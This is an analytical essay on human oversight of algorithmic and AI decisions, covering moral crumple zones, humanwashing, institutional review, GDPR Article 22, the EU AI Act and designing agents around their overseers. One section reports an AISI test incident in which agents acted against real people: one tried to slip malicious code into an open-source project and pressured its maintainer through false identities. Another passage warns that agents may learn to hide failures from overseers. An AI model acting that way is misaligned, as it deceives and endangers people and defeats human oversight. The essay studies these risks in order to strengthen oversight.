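Green's first criticism is that people cannot perform the oversight that any of these policies requires. An agency can escape a rule against solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the documents that call for meaningful oversight defines it precisely, and several recommend explaining the algorithm's output,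 which can backfire.

Green acknowledges some contrary evidence, including the child-welfare workers who overrode many erroneous scores. Part of his case rests on studies that judge people by how accurately they predict. But officials sometimes override a score for reasons the algorithm doesn't take into account, such as a defendant's family circumstances, and this can improve the decision even if it makes the prediction less accurate. Green replies that people seldom balance such reasons well against the score, because they give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises.

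The second flaw is that the promise of human oversight makes faulty systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled, in *State v. Loomis*, that judges could consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here. If the scores are not allowed to change any sentence, they cannot improve sentencing, and there is no reason to use them. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, and Green thinks it should have resolved them before allowing the program into court instead of leaving them to individual judges.

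He applies the same reasoning to any system that officials would trust only with frequent overrides. They should improve it or, if they cannot, stop using it. The need for a reviewer, a common argument for human oversight, thus becomes evidence against the system.

Even a perfect reviewer would not meet every objection. Some critics oppose police facial recognition because it expands surveillance. A reviewer who caught every false match would not address that concern, and might make the technology harder to oppose.

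### The moral crumple zone

Green also argues that human oversight shifts blame from agency leaders and vendors to the staff who operate the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, for example, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

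One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room gave operators misleading information about the water, and they shut off pumps that were still cooling the core. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects that this account left out the control room's designers and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

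Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had returned control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. An autopilot that does this has met its standard even if the handover causes an accident, so the pilot is the only component that can be said to have failed.

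The same thing can happen to people hired specifically to supervise. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had misidentified her. The Volvo's own safety features would probably have stopped the car in time, but they were off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down, possibly at her phone. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and when Elish wrote about the crash, the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter. Elish asks whether anyone should have had that job, given what engineers already knew about handovers.

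Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Its operators could not see the fault, and the story became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. She writes about public perception, not legal liability, and she doesn't oppose automation, which she credits with making air travel much safer.

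A nominal reviewer is easy to blame, because their approval on file suggests that they had a chance to prevent the harm. The error rates don't measure this harm to the reviewer. Everyone else may be harmed too, because an organisation that has found someone to blame has less reason to repair the system.

Removing the reviewer would protect that person from blame, but the blame might shift to someone else. Elish notes that Google attributed its self-driving cars' accidents to other drivers, although an unusual number were rear-end collisions. Perhaps the cars were slower or more cautious than the drivers behind them expected. If so, those drivers became the crumple zone, taking the blame for accidents that both sides had helped to cause.

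### Humanwashing

Organisations can also exploit a nominal reviewer before anything goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues describe companies and commentators who mention a human in the loop to present a system in the best light, without disclosing its possible downsides. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

They think the word "loop" misleads. In a remotely supervised robot, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, so a supervisor can join a real loop and change what the robot does. A program that scores benefit claims has no such loop. In everyday speech, someone kept "in the loop" receives information but usually need not act. The phrase can therefore suggest that a person has control when they have only been informed.

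Companies can also have legal reasons to use nominal oversight. Some GDPR rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Under rules like these, a company may benefit from saying that a person is involved, whatever that person does.

Wilson and colleagues suggest testing claims of human involvement by first asking whether the human helps to train the system or to make its decisions. If the human helps to make decisions, they then ask what effect that person has and whether anyone has shown it. If no effect is evident, the claim is probably humanwashing. The test puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, but it cannot distinguish a useless reviewer from one whose effect nobody has measured. A company that has never checked whether its reviewers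 have an effect may be misleading itself as well as its customers. *Humanwashing* does not estimate how common the practice is.

### Institutional oversight

Green thinks human oversight fails, but he does not think governments should simply remove the reviewer and let algorithms decide alone, or ban algorithms altogether. He proposes replacing reliance on case-by-case checks with institutional oversight, in which an agency must publicly justify a system before using it for important decisions.

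In the first stage, the agency writes a report. It has to show that the system does not cross a "red line", a use so harmful that no safeguard could make it acceptable. Green counts facial recognition and predictive policing among these. For other systems, the agency considers how far the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is, relative to what is at stake. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous, open tests have shown it to be accurate and fair. Together the two answers suggest who should decide:

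| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm, mainly or alone | People, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency also needs evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the staff who would use the system, and monitoring after adoption. He would presume that human oversight is ineffective until the agency shows otherwise.

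In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the system without approval. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent for surveillance technology. The council discusses their reports at a public meeting before it votes. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must respond to comments on it.

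Green and the engineers disagree less than they first appear to. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm handle routine decisions mostly alone, and warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. Waymo has people decide before deployment whether its software is ready. They differ on who has to be convinced, since Waymo judges its cars by its own readiness framework and Green wants an agency to persuade a body that answers to the public.

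That body may not be equipped for the task. A city councillor would have to judge whether a predictive model is accurate and fair, and whether staff will behave at work as they did in an experiment. The agency that wants the system writes the report and may depend on the vendor for much of its information. Green would require agencies to disclose the source code and training data, but this helps only if someone competent examines them. He admits that robust public participation remains "an open challenge".

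Approval could also become a formality. Suppose a council receives 40 reports a year, nearly all of which look sound. Its members have a few evenings to read them and cannot test the claims themselves. They would have to explain rejecting a system that neighbouring cities use, but probably not approving it. Their position is much like that of the caseworker who can agree with the program in one click. An empty approval might create more false assurance than an empty review, because the system would appear to have the public's consent. Green describes how the Cambridge procedure works but gives no record of what the council has turned down.

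Some of the problems that undermine a caseworker's oversight would affect a council less. A council decides rarely and doesn't have to act in seconds, and a system's opponents have a strong incentive to find and report its faults. Under notice-and-comment, courts can also check whether the agency took the comments seriously. Lack of expertise is a harder problem, though an agency could reduce it by reporting results that a layperson can compare, such as how many planted errors its staff caught.

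The proposal also treats people and algorithms unequally. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. But when the case for a system is mixed, people keep deciding alone by default, and nobody has to show that they decide well. If an agency cannot afford the experiments, the public may suffer from human errors that a decent tool would have prevented. Green answers that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its decisions in other ways, but his procedure doesn't require such reform.

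Finally, both of Green's stages come before adoption, and governments already run many systems that never went through a similar process. It takes time to withdraw such a system or to make it good enough to run without a reviewer. In the meantime, an agency has to decide whether to keep its weak reviewer.

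## The case for keeping a person even when the check is weak

The agency has reason to hesitate before removing a weak reviewer, because a reviewer who stops a few errors and rejects few sound outputs still does some good if nothing else changes. According to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), Michigan's program for detecting unemployment fraud was wrong in 93% of the cases it handled alone and 44% of those a person reviewed. An error rate of 44% is terrible, and the reviewers may have had easier cases, but most of the accused would still have wanted a person's review.

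A reviewer who catches few errors can also be valuable if those few are the serious ones. Someone who skims every file might still object to an order to reclaim £900,000 from a pensioner, though Sele and Chugunova's participants showed no particular ability to spot the worst errors.

People can also notice problems that the designers of an automated check didn't anticipate. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions will see that the estimate doesn't apply. This depends on knowing the patient, so a doctor who only approves a list of scores would miss the problem.

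### Who stopped the agent in the AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, came across this kind of problem in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a test in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

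In 10 of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

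AISI had not expected the agents to act against real people and had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. In the meantime, the malicious code did not enter the project because a person had to accept it first.

Whether this supports keeping a *nominal* overseer depends on how the maintainer came to refuse. Reuters (2026) traced the warning to Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. He had no official role in the project and was looking for ways to improve his CV after more than 20 unsuccessful internship applications. When he posted his warning, two accounts, both belonging to the agent, told him he was wrong, and he began to doubt himself. He ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's chatbot,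 Claude, to help assess it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). That confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer closed the request.

Demir was an engaged reviewer who met three of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. He lacked the fourth, the power to reject the code, which the maintainer had. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear whether the maintainer would have spotted the danger without help. Demir was also examining a single change rather than approving commands all day. The incident is therefore poor evidence that people who approve by habit will stop a dangerous action.

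It is better evidence for keeping the approval step. If the project had accepted changes automatically, Demir's warning might have come too late. An inattentive reviewer with the power to refuse can start paying attention when someone else raises the alarm, whereas an organisation that has abolished the post may have nobody to alert. This works best where outsiders can see the work, as they can in an open-source project but not in a benefits office, where they can't read the files.

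AISI does not want to depend on such luck. It writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier, and it is adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Volunteer maintainers are also under growing strain. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that those on smaller projects fear a flood of submissions from agents. After one maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected an agent's contribution, the agent allegedly published a disparaging blog post about him. A maintainer who handles dozens of agent submissions a week could easily develop approval fatigue.

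### Purposes other than catching errors

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons lawmakers might have, several of them unrelated to accuracy. They take no side on whether people or algorithms should make decisions, and say they disagree about it among themselves. They complain that lawmakers rarely specify what the person is supposed to do.

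Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, in *Strange Loops*, distinguish actual human involvement from the mere appearance of it. For some of the nine roles the appearance is enough, while others become a pretence:

| Role | What the person is there to do | What remains if the role is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | A few corrections |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Perhaps the ability to stop it, but not the skill to take over |
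| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A pretence |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as more than data | A pretence |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | A scapegoat |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | All of it, along with the false assurance |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Most of it, if each case still takes time |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | All of it |
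| Interface | Connect the system to its users | Some help for users |

Friction is probably the most useful role a reviewer can still play when the check is weak, because a delay limits the damage even if the reviewer isn't thinking. Suppose a faulty update makes a benefits program reject every claim, and the first complaints arrive after two working days. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each claim will have approved about 190 wrong decisions by then. Without a reviewer, the program could have issued 10,000. But if managers tell the reviewer to spend 15 seconds on each claim, the number rises to about 3,800. Crootof and colleagues mention that regulators could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve every trade. A fixed daily limit or a waiting period would have much the same effect as an inattentive reviewer and would cost less. All of these measures also delay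 sound decisions, which matters to someone who needs the money for rent.

The justificatory role is easier to fake. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. A nominal reviewer might therefore make a decision more acceptable to the public, but people would be accepting it because of a judgement that nobody had made. If the reviewer doesn't understand why the program reached its answer, any reasons they give are rationalisations.

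Arguments from dignity start from the worry that an automated decision reduces a person to their data. In the strong version, human involvement in itself makes a decision more humane, which seems implausible when the reviewer never opened the file. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the reviewer matters because they consider the person's circumstances or give that person a chance to contest the decision, so a reviewer who does neither adds nothing. Some scholars reject the underlying worry altogether; Tal Zarsky calls it "neo-Luddite".

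Hearing appeals serves both purposes better than approving every case. The person appealing can supply facts that the program never had. Contested decisions are also more likely than average to be wrong, so the official has a reason to look closely. An agency could move staff from approving every case to hearing appeals, provided they have the power to reverse decisions. This would not protect people who are too ill to appeal or who never open the letter, and even a weak check beforehand may help them.

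It is valuable to have someone answer for a decision if that person could have decided otherwise. If not, they are only a moral crumple zone. Crootof and colleagues cite the US destroyer *John McCain*, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its captain had switched an error-prone new navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards, and the crew lost track of which station was steering. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. The families had someone to hold responsible, but he had not designed the controls and could not have fixed them.

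### Removal is hard to reverse

An agency can abolish a review team quickly, but might need years to recruit and train another. Crootof and colleagues cite an argument by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron that agencies which rely on automated decisions lose the expertise and flexibility that justified giving them authority. Crootof has also argued that translating law into code may make the law harder to change. If the agency doesn't yet know how good the system is, keeping the reviewers for another year preserves the option of human review.

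However, keeping a caseworker who has spent years agreeing with a program preserves the post, its budget and the formal power to overrule the program, but little of her skill at deciding claims. The agency could help preserve that skill by having her decide some claims from scratch, much as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to spend part of each shift in manual control. Putting off the decision about whether to keep the role is also useful only if the agency learns something in the meantime. If it never measures what its reviewers catch, it will have no better basis for deciding next year, and managers will have relied for another year on a check that may not work.

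### Decisions that belong to people

Most of these arguments could fail if the machine were good enough. But some people hold that certain decisions should belong to humans however accurate machines become. The main example is the use of force. On 24 November 2026, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

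The practical reason to keep a person is that machines make mistakes, and people may prevent some of them. That reason weakens as the machines improve. The other reason, which extends the argument from dignity, is that when a weapon selects and kills someone on the basis of sensor data, nobody has considered whether that person should die. This would be true even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, so comparing error rates cannot settle the matter.

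Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, but have not agreed on binding rules. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the treaty's 128 parties reached only a minimal consensus at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 and could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

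Even people who accept the principle may have to weigh it against other harms. Crootof and colleagues note that by 2016 more than thirty countries had air, rocket or missile defences with human-supervised autonomous modes. If a crew had to approve each interception, an incoming rocket might land before they did so. The argument from dignity has little force here, because the target is a rocket rather than a person. A commander can also exercise real judgement earlier, when deciding whether, where and for how long to switch the system on.

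The principle that only people should make certain decisions does not justify keeping a nominal human check. Suppose an operator has five seconds to approve each human target that a machine has chosen, sees only a label and a score, and almost always agrees. The operator's approval is on record, but no one has considered whether the target should die. Anyone who objects to machines making that decision should object to this arrangement too, perhaps more strongly, because it hides that the machine is deciding. The principle requires either an operator who can really decide or no such weapon. A treaty that required only "human approval" would allow the five-second operator, so its drafters would need to specify what the operator must know, and how much time they must have, before an approval counts as a decision.

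## The case for requiring oversight that works, and how the law defines it

Legislators have already written such specifications for decisions about loans, jobs and benefits. They mostly want to keep the human reviewer and set a standard for the role, and they leave data protection authorities and courts to decide who falls short. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want developers to design AI agents around the needs of the people who oversee them.

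If a requirement for effective oversight works, it avoids the main drawbacks of the other positions. Nobody has to wait for a system good enough to run alone, or give up a useful one. But much depends on how the requirement is drafted, because one common kind of rule gives organisations a reason to appoint token reviewers.

### The loophole in "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan would usually count. An organisation may still automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

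A person affected by an automated decision can therefore demand human involvement afterwards as a safeguard. But human involvement before the decision can take the case outside Article 22, so that the article's safeguards do not apply.

Suppose a lender's program refuses 100,000 applications a year. If the process is fully automated and 3% of applicants contest the refusal, reconsidering their cases at 40 minutes each takes 2,000 hours of staff time. Having someone click through every refusal at 15 seconds each takes about 417 hours. If those clicks count as human involvement, applicants cannot use Article 22 to demand a second look. The figures are invented, but lenders do have an incentive to choose the clicks, even though hearing appeals is usually a better check than approving every refusal.

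### Token involvement under the GDPR

Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this before the GDPR took effect. Under their joint *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (Article 29 Working Party, 2017), an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the program's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), sets out the guidelines' test. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

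This reading is now so familiar that *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines the term as a decision taken without *meaningful* human involvement, although Article 22 does not include the word "meaningful".

The guidelines' test covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but leaves out the reviewer's workload, tiredness and incentives. National authorities have since added detail. According to Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*, Spain's AEPD offers questions for judging a reviewer's role objectively, beginning with whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome. The Dutch authority consulted on its guidance in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drawing on research, a few court decisions and its staff's experience. The final version, summarised in Digital Policy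 Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, applies to every sector and requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

The EDPS suggests a stricter starting point, though it says it is not interpreting the law. It recommends that organisations presume a system is deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. One example it gives is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the rating. Under this presumption, the force would have had to treat the tool as the decision-maker and design its oversight accordingly.

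Courts have also examined whether human involvement was meaningful. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff in Kraków had examined the drivers' cases, and a lower court had accepted this as human involvement. The appeal court found that the staff's involvement amounted to little more than a "purely symbolic act", and the drivers won a right to information about how Uber had reached the decisions.

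The EU Court of Justice closed a different gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could say its staff had made the decision, and the bureau, which knew how the score worked, could deny having made one.

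After this ruling, a signature at the end of the process matters less than how much the score determines the result. The ruling also had consequences well outside banking, leading Dutch finance ministers, for example, to doubt whether their tax authority's profiling was lawful.

However, a score's strong influence on decisions does not prove poor oversight, any more than a high approval rate does. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, which could also happen if careful bank employees checked each score. The SCHUFA test could therefore treat a good reviewer as absent. That mistake seems tolerable because it gives customers a possibly unnecessary right to contest the decision, whereas the opposite mistake leaves them with an ineffective reviewer and no right to another.

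The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it, and in October 2026, member states agreed their position on simplifying data protection rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### Newer laws in Britain, California and the EU

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, California's privacy regulations, the state's No Robo Bosses Act and the EU's AI Act each treat the loophole differently:

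| Rule | When its duties apply | What the person must have or do |
|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision has "no meaningful human involvement" | The Act gives no full list, but ministers may specify what counts |
| California privacy regulations | Technology replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
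| California No Robo Bosses Act | An employer relies solely or primarily on a system to discipline or fire someone | Corroborate the output before anyone acts on it, if the employer relies on it primarily |
| EU AI Act | The system has a high-risk use, whoever makes the final decision | Have competence, training, authority and support, and be able to override or stop the system |

The British Act puts into statute what the European guidelines say about token reviewers. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Since February 2026, the Act has also let British organisations automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the GDPR's three narrow conditions, provided they inform people and let them contest the result with a human. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A lender, for example,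 now has less reason to hire someone to click through decisions just to avoid the "automated" label. However, ministers have the power to define meaningful involvement, and they could use it either to let token review count or to rule it out.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Anchoring makes this hard for anyone who sees the output first, so the standard seems to call for reviewers who form a view before they look. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need the practical power to act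 on that view in the time available.

The committee also objects that large AI developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. It recommends an AI Bill, and in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) its chair calls for a single regulator with the power to enforce the rules. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by its deadline for replying.

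California's privacy regulations, which businesses must comply with from January 2027, define human involvement more precisely than the British Act. A reviewer counts only if they analyse the output and can change the decision. An early draft also covered technology that substantially helped a person to decide, but the regulator removed this from the final version. A company can therefore still take a system outside the rules by adding a reviewer who meets the definition.

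The state's employment law covers more cases because it applies even when a person makes the decision but relies mainly on the machine's output. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) traces the problem to a 2018 letter in which Amazon's lawyer wrote that a system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without supervisors' input. Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said supervisors could override the system. From July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on such a system will need a person to corroborate its output.

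The effect of requiring corroboration depends on what evidence counts. SmarterArticles warns that a person may check the machine against the machine's own data. If a scanner wrongly records a worker as idle, a manager who checks only that record will confirm the error. A manager who asks the worker what happened might discover that a conveyor belt had broken down.

### Article 14 and the duties of deployers

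The EU's AI Act largely avoids the "solely" loophole, because its duties depend on the system's purpose. The uses it classes as high-risk include recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits and some police work. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants has these duties even if a manager makes every final choice.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them.

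*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* treats these requirements as additional to the GDPR's demand for meaningful involvement. The two laws can apply to the same decision. A bank whose reviewer considers the whole file might satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR but still break the AI Act by failing to train her to recognise the scoring system's typical mistakes.

For systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This should help, but the reviewers could still miss most false matches. If each independently caught 13.6% of them, the two together would catch about 25%, and fewer if the second trusted the first. The Act lets legislators waive the rule for policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

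A human role can still take a system out of the high-risk category. Some systems on the list are exempt if they do not materially influence decisions, for instance because they only prepare a file for someone else to assess. A provider might claim this exemption while knowing the assessor will usually follow the file. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which limits the harm, and the provider must document its reasons.

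The high-risk duties have not yet had much chance to work. They were due to apply in August 2026, but after this year's changes, most global companies have until December 2027 to comply, according to McClune's *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (2026).

### Designing agents around the overseer

A law can require a competent overseer, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI wears down the abilities needed to do it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They think current agents make this worse because developers measure speed and completed tasks and leave users to manage the checking.

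Training may then reinforce the problem, because developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. A tired user might accept a dubious plan that reads smoothly, even if an alert user would not approve it. If the developer counts both users' responses as evidence of quality, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which make mistakes harder for the next user to notice. An agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect might also hide failures there. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk they have not measured.

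They consider real-time oversight unavoidable. An agent chooses its own steps, so developers cannot list every sequence of actions in advance, and testing enough of them would cost most deployers too much. Checking only the finished result would miss some errors and catch others too late. They therefore propose more than twenty mechanisms, some for developers and some for the organisations that use agents.

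Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a company's customer records to a new database. Before seeing the agent's plan, she writes down how she would do it, which protects her from anchoring on that plan and leaves a record for later audits. The agent works within fixed limits and doesn't interrupt her for routine steps. It groups related changes so that she can judge them together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement. Before the agent deletes the old records, the interface prompts her to state the assumption behind her approval. It may also show her several options instead of a single proposal to accept or reject.

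Her employer watches for signs that she has stopped reviewing. She might approve complex changes as quickly as simple ones, disagree less often as the day goes on, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The employer can also plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, and treat any she misses as a sign that she needs a break, a different task or retraining. The agent can face similar tests. If someone asks it to summarise a file they have deliberately deleted, it should report that the file is missing.

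She would also do some of her work without AI to keep her skills, and share long or dangerous tasks with colleagues. Nobody would judge her by how much output she approved. Ideally, someone who did not benefit from the agent's work would review it.

The last idea is difficult to reconcile with how people use agents. A freelance developer is both the user and the overseer, and wants the job finished. Even in a large company, a separate reviewer would need time to learn what the agent was doing, which could cancel much of the time it saved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers might reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer could, for example, leave each request open for two minutes while reading something else. Users also tend to dislike designs that make them rely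 less on AI, so a company that adopts these ideas when its competitors don't may lose customers. This is a reason to make some of them compulsory, but the AI Act's high-risk duties would not normally cover an ordinary coding agent.

Some people think the problem will pass because users may learn to supervise agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but they point out that explanations can mislead and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session.

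A third objection is that oversight will matter less as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. The best answer from supporters of requiring effective oversight is that training on human preferences doesn't avoid the weakness of human review, because a system trained on the preferences of tired reviewers may learn to please them. Other alignment methods might still succeed, but a developer would need some way to tell whether they had.

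A more serious problem for their position is that they don't estimate how much any mechanism would raise the catch rate. Experiments would have to show whether such aids keep people attentive. They note that people rarely ask whether a given system can be overseen effectively at all, yet the remedies they list for missed canaries all concern the reviewer. Green would treat repeated failure as evidence against using the system. If a well-rested, well-trained developer still misses most of the planted errors, another break will not help, and her employer should restrict what the agent can do.

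### Asking for proof

The weakness of most of the legal rules is that they describe what overseers should know and be able to do but seldom require anyone to show that overseers catch errors. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The provider must also document the oversight measures the system needs, and certain deployers must describe how they will implement them, but neither has to report what share of errors overseers catch.

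An organisation could therefore train its reviewers, give them written authority to override the system and put a stop button on every screen, and they could still catch only 13.6% of errors. McClune complains that nobody has explained exactly how companies should comply with the human oversight requirement or how anyone will enforce it. She mentions that several contractors OpenAI relied on to grade its models' answers reportedly lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. They were presumably competent and trained for the work, and officially a person was still judging the answers.

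Supporters of these laws can reply that regulators and courts can ask for proof without a new rule. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, an organisation must be able to show that it complies. If it claims that its decisions fall outside Article 22 because its reviewers have real influence, a regulator can ask for evidence of that influence. The ICO's guidance on AI, which predates the 2025 Act, warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Crick also argues that claims of meaningful oversight need evidence.

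A small sample of planted errors is enough to expose a very weak check, as long as reviewers can't tell which ones they are. Suppose a regulator requires reviewers to catch at least half of 20 errors planted among their ordinary cases. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors overall would catch about three of the 20 and have less than one chance in 5,000 of passing. One who catches 90% would almost certainly pass.

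Enforcement has not yet gone that far. The largest case again concerns Uber. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch authority acted on complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The fine is the second largest so far under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

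The fine shows that breaking Article 22 can be expensive. It is much weaker evidence about how the law treats token reviewers, because the authority found, in the words of the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a "complete absence of human intervention". Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. A company that wanted only to avoid a similar fine might decide to hire someone just to click "confirm". The Amsterdam ruling, which gave drivers information, should discourage that, but it did not set a standard for how well a reviewer must perform.

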